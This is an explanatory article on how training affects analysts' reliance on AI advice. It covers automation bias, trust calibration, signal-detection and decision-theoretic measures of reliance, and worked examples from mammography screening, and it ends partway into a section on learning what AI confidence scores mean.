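# How training affects expert judgement and trust calibration when analysts work with AI advice

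## Analysts, AI advice and appropriate reliance

Analysts are professionals who interpret evidence to reach a judgement, such as radiologists, diagnosticians and intelligence officers. They increasingly work with AI advice, which is a recommendation from software that they may accept, modify or reject. Research on how people use this advice grew out of older work on pilots, ships' crews and plant operators. Its practical aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Training is one way to achieve this, along with better systems and working procedures.

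Suppose a radiologist reads a screening mammogram and judges it normal. An AI system then marks a small region as suspicious and recommends recalling the woman for further tests. The radiologist looks again and still sees only overlapping tissue. The report is due today, but it may take months to learn whether the region is cancerous. The radiologist can follow the AI's advice or reject it, and the advice can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

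| | The advice is right (there is a cancer) | The advice is wrong (there is none) |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist accepts it | Cancer found: appropriate reliance | Healthy woman recalled: over-reliance |
| The radiologist rejects it | Cancer missed: under-reliance | Needless tests avoided: appropriate reliance |

The radiologist has to accept or reject the advice without knowing whether it is right. Someone who accepts all advice never under-relies, but over-relies whenever the advice is wrong. Rejecting all advice has the opposite effect. Training that only makes people more or less willing to accept advice therefore reduces one error and increases the other. To reduce both, people need to be able to tell right advice from wrong.

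Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. It can cause commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice, such as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the system marked her image. It can also cause omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system gave no alert, such as when a radiologist overlooks a cancer in an unmarked part of the image. Omission errors are easy to overlook in research because a test that scores only people's responses to marks can't detect them.

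Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. In their influential review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. They also describe laboratory studies in which people who watched a highly reliable system while doing other tasks became worse at noticing its failures, whereas people with nothing else to do caught almost all of them. Researchers found the same when they repeated the work with highly experienced pilots and with rarer faults. But checking takes time, so a person who checks a very reliable system only occasionally may be making a sensible trade-off.

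### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They treat reliance as behaviour. In their model, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure, the effort of using the system and confidence in one's own skill also affect this process. A diagnostician may therefore trust a program but ignore it because opening its output takes too long, or distrust it but follow its advice at the end of a long shift.

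In an early experiment, reported in 1994, Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice. The information helped people match their confidence to the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) describe this study in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*. They also found that researchers have no agreed definition of appropriate trust and often confuse it with appropriate reliance. The distinction matters when judging a training course, because a course may correct what people believe about a system without changing how they use it.

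Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in an AI and the AI's actual reliability. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. With poor resolution, a person trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one about equally. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A radiologist with high specificity might trust a system on calcifications, distrust it on dense tissue, and adjust again after a software update. If a radiologist's trust only matched the system's average accuracy, it would be well calibrated but would give little help in deciding whether to rely on the system for a particular mammogram.

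Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper on how people use automation supplied the terms misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or under-use, which they often traced to false alarms. These pile up when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is. For example, if 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, and a system flags 90 per cent of the cancers and 5 per cent of the healthy women, about eleven flags in twelve are false. A radiologist who starts to dismiss the flags because most are false will eventually miss a cancer.

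Parasuraman and Riley had in mind the operator who switches a system on or off. With AI advice, over-reliance and under-reliance concern single recommendations, so the same analyst can do both within an hour. Parasuraman and Riley also used "abuse" for automation that designers and managers introduce without regard to its effect on human performance, so some bad reliance begins with their decisions rather than the analyst's.

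### The decision rule and its two estimates

When the correct answer is not yet known, a simple rule for appropriate reliance is to follow the AI's advice if the AI is more likely than the analyst to be right about that case. This rule treats all mistakes as equally harmful. In cancer screening, a missed tumour usually does more harm than an unnecessary recall, so the analyst must weigh the consequences of each mistake as well as how likely the AI and the analyst are to be right.

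Appropriate reliance depends on how likely the AI is to be right on the particular case, which can differ from its overall accuracy. Suppose the AI is right on 90 per cent of mammograms and the radiologist on 80 per cent, that the question is a plain yes or no, and that their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases there will be 18 in which only the AI is right (0.9 × 0.2) and 8 in which only the radiologist is (0.1 × 0.8). So when the two disagree, the AI is right 18 times in 26, or about 69 per cent of the time, well below its overall 90 per cent. A radiologist with nothing else to go on should still follow it. But if the image shows an old surgical scar of a kind that the system often mistakes for a tumour, the radiologist may be more likely to be right. Following the AI every time would give 90 correct answers in 100, and overruling it in only the 8 cases where the radiologist alone is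 right would raise that to 98.

The rule therefore requires an estimate of the AI and an estimate of oneself, and people get both wrong. Before they have seen a system at work, people commonly assume that machines are perfect, and they lose that blind faith once they witness an error, according to Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own performance and was exactly as good. In another study, a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among people driving in a familiar city, where they felt sure of themselves, than among people driving in an unfamiliar one.

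Much research on trust calibration has addressed only how likely the AI is to be correct, usually by displaying its confidence. Ma and Lei (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, also tried to estimate how likely the person is to be correct. They approximated how each person makes decisions, used this to estimate the person's performance on similar cases, and adjusted what the person saw according to how that estimate compared with the AI's likelihood of being correct. In an experiment with 293 participants, this led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone. The method changes what people see and does not train them, but the result suggests that people benefit from knowing their own weak spots.

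*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* separates three causes of poor decisions about using automation. People may not notice that they can choose between the automated and the manual option, may misjudge the value of either, or may knowingly take the worse one. Training people to estimate the value of each option more accurately addresses misjudgement. It would probably do little for a physician who believes the AI is right but overrules it for fear of a lawsuit.

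### Why a person with an AI can do worse than the AI alone

A person and an AI together get more cases right than the AI alone only if the person replaces more wrong recommendations with right answers than right recommendations with wrong answers. When the person is more accurate than the AI, the pair does worse than the person alone if wrong advice leads the person to abandon more right answers than good advice adds.

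*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment that shows both results with the same design and the same pool of crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online for pay. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. For every 100 reviews, people overruled four more right recommendations than wrong ones. When classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone again scored 73 per cent, but people alone scored 81 per cent and people with the AI 90 per cent, a net gain of 17 correct answers per 100 over the AI alone. Vaccaro et al. hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

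"When combinations of humans and AI are useful" is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results. It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Effects are measured in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), an effect called human augmentation in the paper. But the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average there was no synergy. More important for analysts, the result depended on which was better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but fell well short of the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's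 input, which is how most analysts work.

These figures are now a historical baseline, since most of the experiments used AI that predates today's generative systems. In October 2026 the same team published *AutoAnalysis*, an update that covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to search the literature, select studies and extract the numbers. It draws on 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This loss is larger than the one found in 2024, but that is weak evidence of a decline, because the intervals overlap and the two analyses share almost no studies. The new estimate also rests on just 54 experiments, because few researchers tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. In both analyses the results vary so much between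 studies that the average is a poor guide to any one hospital or agency. The split by relative strength should worry employers of analysts, because in the earlier data the combination lost most when the person was weaker than the AI, and more analysts will be in that position as AI systems improve.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that individuals improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with an AI, even on items that the AI could not solve alone. This gain is measured against the person working alone, so it is augmentation in the sense above. In a second dataset, where people received one-way advice, they gained nothing on the items where the AI erred. A bare recommendation on a scan is much closer to one-way advice.

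Medical studies often omit the stricter comparison, which is against the AI alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 67 compared diagnostic work with and without AI. Only 36 of those 67 also reported how the AI did alone. The other 31 can show that clinicians improved with AI, but not whether they did better than the AI would have alone.

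How much AI advice can improve an analyst's accuracy depends on how often the two make mistakes on different cases. If they go wrong on the same cases, even perfect judgement about when to accept advice gains nothing, because neither has the right answer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) raises this problem for research work, where people and machines may draw on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions.

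Often, the analyst or the AI cannot be left to decide alone, even if one performs better than the other. Vaccaro and her co-authors note that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation, and Strong and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. As long as an analyst has to sign the report, it is worth improving how well that analyst judges which advice to accept and which to reject.

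### Four things called training

Researchers use "training" for different activities. One is practice, in which analysts work through a series of cases with AI advice, usually seeing the correct answer after each one. They can check both the AI's advice and their own judgements against those answers, so practice can in principle inform their estimates of how accurate each is.

Exposure to errors means showing analysts wrong AI recommendations in training, before they make decisions with real stakes. Trainers often insert these errors on purpose, and they are then called seeded errors. This exposure counters the assumption that the AI is perfect, but it can also make analysts so suspicious that they reject good advice along with the bad.

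A tutorial on a particular system explains what that system does, how accurate it is and where it tends to fail. Lee and See cite work with air traffic controllers in which training made trust more appropriate when a decision aid's reliability varied with the situation. A tutorial gives analysts the kind of knowledge the rule requires, about this system on this sort of case, but that knowledge goes out of date when the vendor changes the software.

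General courses teach AI literacy. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, distinguishes this general knowledge, which a person brings to any system, from an understanding of how one particular system works. A physician may learn from such a course that image classifiers can fail on scans from unfamiliar equipment, but will not learn how often their own department's classifier fails this way or how often they would have caught the failure.

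Real programmes mix training methods. A one-day workshop may include a lecture, then a demonstration of one product, then practice cases, a few with deliberately wrong AI advice. If evaluators only compare the whole workshop with no training, they cannot tell which part made the difference.

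## Measuring reliance, calibration and decision quality

To find out whether training has improved an analyst's reliance, an evaluator needs to know what the analyst would have decided without the AI. If a radiologist and an AI system both call a scan normal, the radiologist may have followed the advice or ignored it. In most experiments, participants therefore answer alone, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. This design comes from research on human advisers, where it is called the judge-advisor system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, and in 20 of them participants answered in two or more steps.

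Asking people to answer before they see the advice has drawbacks. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that in many real jobs people see the case and the advice together, and that people who have already answered may stay too close to that answer (anchoring). An analyst could then look more stubborn in the test than at work. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 participants classify 216 images alone and then, one to ten days later, classify them again with advice. The delay probably weakens anchoring, but people don't answer identically from one day to the next, so some answers would have changed without any advice.

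When a system only marks suspicious regions, evaluators should treat an unmarked scan as advice that the scan is normal, so that the results include omission errors.

### Weight of advice and the two reliance rates

When the answer is a number, the usual measure is weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a physician puts the chance of cancer at 20 per cent, the AI puts it at 60, and the physician moves to 50. The weight of advice is the physician's shift divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice, which here is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means the physician adopted it. The measure is undefined when the first estimate and the advice are the same. It also shows only how far the physician moved, so 0.75 is a good result if the patient has cancer and a bad one if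 not.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two rates for yes-or-no answers. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept the right answer, among those where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. Both run from 0 to 1. They exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI.

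An invented example shows how the rates work. An analyst and an AI each judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst right at first | 60 | 10 |
| Analyst wrong at first | 20 | 10 |

Working alone, the analyst gets 70 of 100 cases right and the AI gets 80. Both are right in 60 cases and both are wrong in 10. Each case has only two possible answers, so they give the same answer when both are wrong. They therefore agree in 70 cases and disagree in 30. If the analyst never changes an answer the AI agrees with, the 60 shared correct answers stay right, the 10 shared errors stay wrong, and the final score depends on the 30 disagreements.

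Before training, the analyst switches to right advice in 16 of 20 cases (0.80) and resists wrong advice in 3 of 10 (0.30), for a score of 60 + 16 + 3 = 79. Accepting all of the AI's advice would score 80.

Suppose the analyst takes a course in suspicion, which warns that the AI makes mistakes and urges care. The analyst then switches to right advice in only 8 of 20 cases but resists wrong advice in 7 of 10, and the score falls to 75. If the analyst instead takes a course in discrimination, which teaches how to recognise the cases this AI gets wrong, the analyst switches to right advice in 15 of 20 cases and resists wrong advice in 7 of 10, for a score of 82.

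Both courses raise the number of AI errors that the analyst catches from 3 in 10 to 7 in 10, so an evaluator who tested only with seeded errors would rate them equally good. But the analyst also rejects right advice in 8 more cases after the course in suspicion, and in only 1 more after the course in discrimination. Since the course in suspicion stops the analyst from accepting wrong advice in just 4 cases, it could still be worth having if accepting wrong advice did more than twice as much harm as rejecting right advice, though the course in discrimination would be better even then.

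An older measure, which Raees and Papangelis found in 10 of their 22 experiments, treats every final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. By that measure the untrained analyst over-relies in 17 cases, although in 10 of them the analyst had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Another 10 experiments used the rates from Schemmer and colleagues, which avoid this problem. However, one rate covers only cases the analyst first got wrong and the other only cases the analyst first got right, and training can change which cases are in each group. If a course also improves the analyst's own reading, the easier cases drop out of the first group, leaving harder ones. Relative AI reliance could then fall even though the analyst has improved at everything.

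Either rate can also mislead when read alone. In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the reviews shown. People who saw only the advice kept their right answers 71.9 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, which the researchers took as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice well. But when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they rejected the advice 70.4 per cent of the time. They rejected most advice that contradicted their first answer, at almost the same rate whether it was right or wrong.

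### d' and criterion

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two things. Imagine that each recommendation strikes the analyst as more or less plausible. Right recommendations seem more plausible on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the analyst accepts whatever lies above some cut-off. Discrimination, written d', is the distance between the average plausibility of right advice and that of wrong advice, in standard deviations. The criterion is the position of the cut-off. With H for the share of right advice that the analyst accepts and F for the share of wrong advice that the analyst accepts:

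d' = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.3) is about −0.52. The formulas assume that plausibility varies equally for right and wrong advice. A d' of 0 means that the analyst can't tell right advice from wrong. The analyst leans towards accepting advice if the criterion is negative and towards rejecting it if the criterion is positive.

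Before training, H over the 30 disagreements is 16 ÷ 20 = 0.80 and F is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70. So d' is 0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32, and the criterion is −0.68. The same calculations for the two courses give the figures below.

| | Before training | After the course in suspicion | After the course in discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Wrong advice resisted | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
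| Correct answers in 100 | 79 | 75 | 82 |
| d' | 0.32 | 0.27 | 1.20 |
| Criterion | −0.68 | 0.39 | −0.08 |

The course in suspicion greatly shifted the analyst's cut-off for accepting AI advice but left d', which measures how well the analyst tells correct advice from incorrect advice, almost unchanged. After the course in discrimination, d' was nearly four times as high, and the analyst had no bias towards accepting or rejecting advice.

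Applying the formula to the average rates in the hotel-review experiment gives a d' of about 0.04 for people who saw only the AI's advice, which means they showed almost no discrimination. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI's advice helped a little, raising d' to about 0.23.

The value of d' depends on which cases the evaluator counts. If the 70 agreements are also counted as accepted advice, d' is 0.61 before training and 0.65 after the course in suspicion, so a course that taught no discrimination appears to have taught a little. d' is also sensitive to single cases when counts are small. If the untrained analyst had resisted wrong advice in 4 cases instead of 3, d' would have been 0.59 instead of 0.32, which is one reason why a short test provides little evidence. And because z has no finite value at 0 or 1, d' can't be calculated for someone who accepts every right recommendation.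 Peters and Scharlau dealt with this by adding half a case to every count.

Experiments show both patterns. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people switched to right advice more often when explanations gave examples than when they listed the features the AI had used, but the examples also made people worse at keeping right answers when the advice was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the AI was wrong, however, people overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them. The paper found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If the AI is usually right, people who accept its advice more readily will score higher overall.

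Peters and Scharlau instead used d' to measure how well people classified the images themselves, and looked at how much advice changed it. They told one group to stay sceptical and decide case by case when to rely on the AI. When the advice was right, d' rose by 1.4 in this group and by 1.5 in the other, a small but credible difference. When the advice was wrong, d' fell by 0.64 and 0.68 respectively, which is too close to tell whether the groups differed. The sceptical instruction therefore reduced the benefit of good advice and gave little or no protection from bad advice. The participants were students and online recruits sorting geometric shapes or spotting AI-generated pictures, so the size of the effect may not be the same for professionals.

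### Separating misplaced reliance from failure to tell cases apart

An evaluator may also want to know how many wrong answers each weakness causes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures this by comparing the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and knows how likely each answer is to be right in similar cases.

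Their baseline is the score from always following either the analyst or the AI, whichever is better overall. In the worked example that is the AI, which scores 80. Their benchmark is the rational decision-maker's score. If the cases contain enough information to settle every disagreement, the benchmark is 90, because neither the analyst nor the AI gets the other 10 cases right. The difference between the baseline and the benchmark, here 10 points, is the most that a person could add.

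Guo and colleagues then define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person sides with the AI, and ask how well the rational decision-maker would do at that same level. Before training, the analyst sides with the AI in 23 of the 30 disagreements, and the AI is right in 16 of those and wrong in 7. A rational decision-maker who had to accept 23 recommendations would accept all 20 right ones and only 3 wrong ones, and would score 87. The drop from 90 to 87 is the reliance loss, which comes from accepting advice too often. The further drop to the analyst's actual score of 79 is the discrimination loss, which comes from accepting advice in the wrong cases.

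| | Recommendations accepted, of 30 | Best score at that level | Reliance loss | Actual score | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23 | 87 | 3 | 79 | 8 |
| After the course in suspicion | 11 | 81 | 9 | 75 | 6 |
| After the course in discrimination | 18 | 88 | 2 | 82 | 6 |

Guo and colleagues make losses comparable across experiments by dividing each loss by the difference between the baseline and the benchmark. The untrained analyst's losses then become 0.3 and 0.8.

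In the table, the discrimination loss is 6 after both courses, although d' is 0.27 after one and 1.20 after the other. The loss counts the points the analyst could gain by accepting correct recommendations in place of wrong ones, while accepting the same number overall. After either course, the analyst accepts three wrong recommendations, and each swap would gain two points. The loss therefore measures the points that better choices could still gain, not the analyst's ability to tell good advice from bad. It can shrink merely because the analyst accepts little advice, so an evaluation of training also needs to report d'.

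The framework clears up an apparent contradiction. Accepting wrong advice accounts for 7 of the 11 points between the untrained analyst and the benchmark, even though the analyst scores 79 and blind acceptance scores 80, which looks like too little reliance. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in published experiments, where teams did worse than the AI alone but researchers traced most of the loss to people accepting its errors.

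They reanalysed three such experiments, all with online participants. One used questions from the American law-school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the people. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely too much on the AI. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a course that only made people more cautious would have helped little. In a second experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the people that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, so no training could have shown much benefit over the AI alone.

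The credibility of an estimated discrimination loss depends on the benchmark. If the AI's errors were random and nothing in the case revealed them, the rational decision-maker would follow the AI in every disagreement and score 80, the same as the baseline. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a high estimate, which treats the outcome of every case as knowable, and a low one, which groups similar cases. Their main results use the high estimate, and their conclusions held under the low one. But some of the loss in the high estimate may be impossible for any human to recover.

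### Calibration of stated confidence

To measure trust calibration, an evaluator can ask the analyst on each case how likely the AI's recommendation is to be right, then compare the answers with whether it was right. To calculate expected calibration error, a measure from machine learning, the evaluator groups the cases by stated probability and finds the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the share of recommendations that were right. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each group. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

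If an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, an analyst who always gives it an 80 per cent chance of being right has a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. Suppose a colleague says 90 per cent on 80 cases, of which the AI gets 72 right, and 40 per cent on the other 20, of which it gets 8 right. The colleague's calibration error is also 0, but the Brier score is better, at 0.12. The colleague's judgements are also more useful, because in a yes-or-no task, reversing the AI's answers on those 20 cases would make 12 of them right instead of 8 and raise the total to 84. The first analyst doesn't distinguish the cases where the AI is more reliable from those where it is less so, which Lee and See call a lack of resolution. Expected calibration error doesn't measure this. It also depends on how the evaluator groups the cases, and with few cases in each group, even a perfectly calibrated person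 will seem miscalibrated.

The same measures apply to an AI's displayed confidence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 lay participants 20 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that was right on half of them and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. Participants answered, saw the advice and answered again. When the label fitted the advice (high confidence and right, or low confidence and wrong), accuracy rose by 20 percentage points from first to final answer. When the label was the wrong way round, accuracy rose by 2 points. When the AI was right but expressed low confidence, participants who had first answered wrongly mostly kept their answers.

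These labels were better than any real system's could be, because the researchers knew which advice was right and set the labels to match. Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score of 90 per cent accompanies wrong advice one time in ten. The 20 points are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a prediction for real systems. They also don't show whether people could learn over time to discount an overconfident system.

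Evaluators need a correct answer to judge whether reliance or stated confidence was appropriate. A biopsy may provide one for a radiologist, but an intelligence officer may never learn whether an assessment was right, so evaluators have to build tests from old cases with known outcomes. Raees and Papangelis write that existing measures mostly suit tasks where people accept or reject a single answer. These measures fit generative AI poorly because a drafted report can be partly right and the analyst can keep some of it.

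### Why agreement rates can mislead

Many studies report simpler measures, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the common ones. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. Each appeared in 8 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, though neither accounts for whether the advice was right.

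In the worked example, the analyst's final answers match the AI's in 93 cases before training, 81 after the course in suspicion and 88 after the course in discrimination. The AI is right in 80 cases. A manager who thought people should agree with an AI about as often as it is right would pick the course in suspicion, even though the analyst scores lower after it than before training or after the course in discrimination. Schoeffer and colleagues give a formula for the range of scores possible at each level of agreement. By that formula, a person who follows this AI 81 times in 100 could get anywhere from 61 to 99 answers right.

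Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether people can tell good advice from bad. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time and people who follow it at random half the time, and so get half of their answers right. One kind of help makes them follow the AI in only 30 per cent of cases, all of them cases where it is right. Another makes them follow it in 90 per cent of cases and override it only when it is right. Both raise accuracy to 60 per cent. The first group has learned to recognise good advice but needs to accept more of it, while the second has only learned to follow the AI more often. The two groups would need quite different training next, even though their accuracy is the same.

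As a fair compromise, a busy training department can measure accuracy on the initial disagreements alone, for which *Knowing About Knowing* also gives a formula. In the example, this accuracy is 63 per cent before training, 50 per cent after the course in suspicion and 73 per cent after the course in discrimination. The measure ranks the three correctly and needs no statistics, but it doesn't show which kind of mistake has changed.

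Researchers have mostly tried these measures on lay people, who took part in 20 of the 22 experiments. *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024) is an exception that applied the two rates to doctors. The rates are calculated the same way for experts, but experts' initial answers are right more often. There are therefore fewer cases in which the expert is wrong and the AI is right, which makes estimates of how often experts take good advice less certain.

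### Trust questionnaires

Questionnaires cost less than any of these methods, and an organisation that has just run a course will be tempted to hand one out. The most widely used trust questionnaire in AI research is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. Seven items measure trust and five measure distrust. Its designers treated the two as opposite ends of a single dimension, so many researchers reverse-score the distrust items and average all twelve.

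Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the scale on 1,485 people who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The answers fitted two factors, trust and distrust, rather than one. A good training course might well leave analysts both more willing to use a system and more watchful for its errors. On the combined score, a rise in both could cancel out and look like no change. Scoring the trust and distrust items separately avoids this. Peters and Scharlau asked one question about trust and one about distrust. As one rating rose, the other fell so consistently that they could not tell from their data whether the two are separate. They suspect that some people answered one question as the reverse of the other.

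Single questions may not separate trust from related judgements. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 lay people in Britain looked at an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions and rated, each time, their trust in the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The three ratings correlated at between 0.87 and 0.93 (1 is a perfect correlation), so people seem to have given much the same answer three times. A 30-item questionnaire about the system as a whole was less sensitive than the case-by-case ratings. Participants saw different sets of lesions, on which the AI did better or worse, and this accounted for 6.4 per cent of the variation in case-by-case trust but only 0.2 per cent in the questionnaire. A general questionnaire could therefore easily miss the effect of a course that taught people to trust the AI on some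 lesions and not on others.

Even a sound measure of attitude predicts behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its advice, accounting for about 18 per cent of the variation. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, highlighting words raised the rate of switching to correct advice by 9 percentage points, while average trust stayed at about 4.4 on a 7-point scale.

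Where trust does predict behaviour, it seems to predict how readily people accept advice (the criterion) more than how well they tell right advice from wrong (discrimination). Peters and Scharlau found that people who reported more trust gained more from right advice (a correlation of 0.38) and lost more from wrong advice (−0.39), as one would expect if they accepted both kinds more readily. During part of the experiment, the AI's accuracy fell in steps from about 90 per cent to 45 per cent and then recovered. Participants' performance also fell and returned to its earlier level, but their reported trust fell and stayed low. Someone relying on the questionnaire alone would have concluded that participants had lost faith in the system, even though they were benefiting from its advice as much as before.

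## Learning from practice with feedback

When analysts practise with feedback, the correct answer to each case also gives them evidence of how accurate the AI is. One way to use that evidence, a form of Bayesian updating, is to treat the analyst's starting belief as a record of imagined earlier cases. Suppose a radiologist expects a new system to be right 70 per cent of the time, and believes this as firmly as if it had already got 7 cases out of 10 right. The estimate falls to 64 per cent (7 out of 11) if the system gets the next case wrong, and rises to 73 per cent (8 out of 11) if it gets it right.

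People follow the rule only loosely. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. On average, they changed their estimates about half as much as the rule requires. But after 67 per cent of trials they didn't change their estimate at all, and when they did, they changed it on average almost as much as the rule requires. Some of those who left their estimate unchanged may have changed their minds by a point or two and not bothered to report it. However, participants who never changed their estimate in 30 trials had started about as close to the AI's true accuracy as everyone else, and they finished further from it than the others,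 with an average error of 30 percentage points against 21.

The original study of these data, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), found that people carried beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. If a hospital uses the same product to flag fractures and draft reports, a radiologist's experience with the drafts may therefore affect how much they trust the flags.

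### Why one failure outweighs one success

People lose trust in a system faster than they gain it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes an early experiment in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Their trust in an automatic pump rose slowly while it worked and dropped sharply after each of two faults. Yang and colleagues tested whether this would still happen when errors were common. They showed 75 young adults 150 pictures and then tested their memory on 40 pairs, each with one picture from the set and one new one. Participants chose a picture, saw a recommendation from an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

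| First answer | Recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When the person's own answers were the same, an error lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it. Psychologists call this negativity bias, but the counting rule produces the same pattern. If someone believes an aid is right 80 per cent of the time, one failure lowers the estimate four times as much as one success raises it, because the failure is more surprising. Without this difference, the estimate would drift upwards, since there are four successes for every failure. A threefold reaction to the errors of a mostly reliable aid is therefore not excessive in itself. The small changes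 also added up to higher trust in the more reliable aids. After 40 trials, average trust was 57 in the aid that was right 70 per cent of the time, 74 in the one at 80 per cent and 82 in the one at 90 per cent.

When participants were right at first and the aid was wrong, trust fell by 3.7 if they ignored the aid and so avoided harm, and by 5.0 if they followed it. The rule doesn't account for this difference, which Yang and colleagues call outcome bias. It suggests that analysts who catch an AI's mistake may learn less about the AI than analysts who accept it.

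### Learning what an AI's confidence means

Many systems display a confidence score with each recommendation, and an analyst who knows what the scores mean can use them to decide which recommendations to accept. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn what the scores mean from feedback alone.

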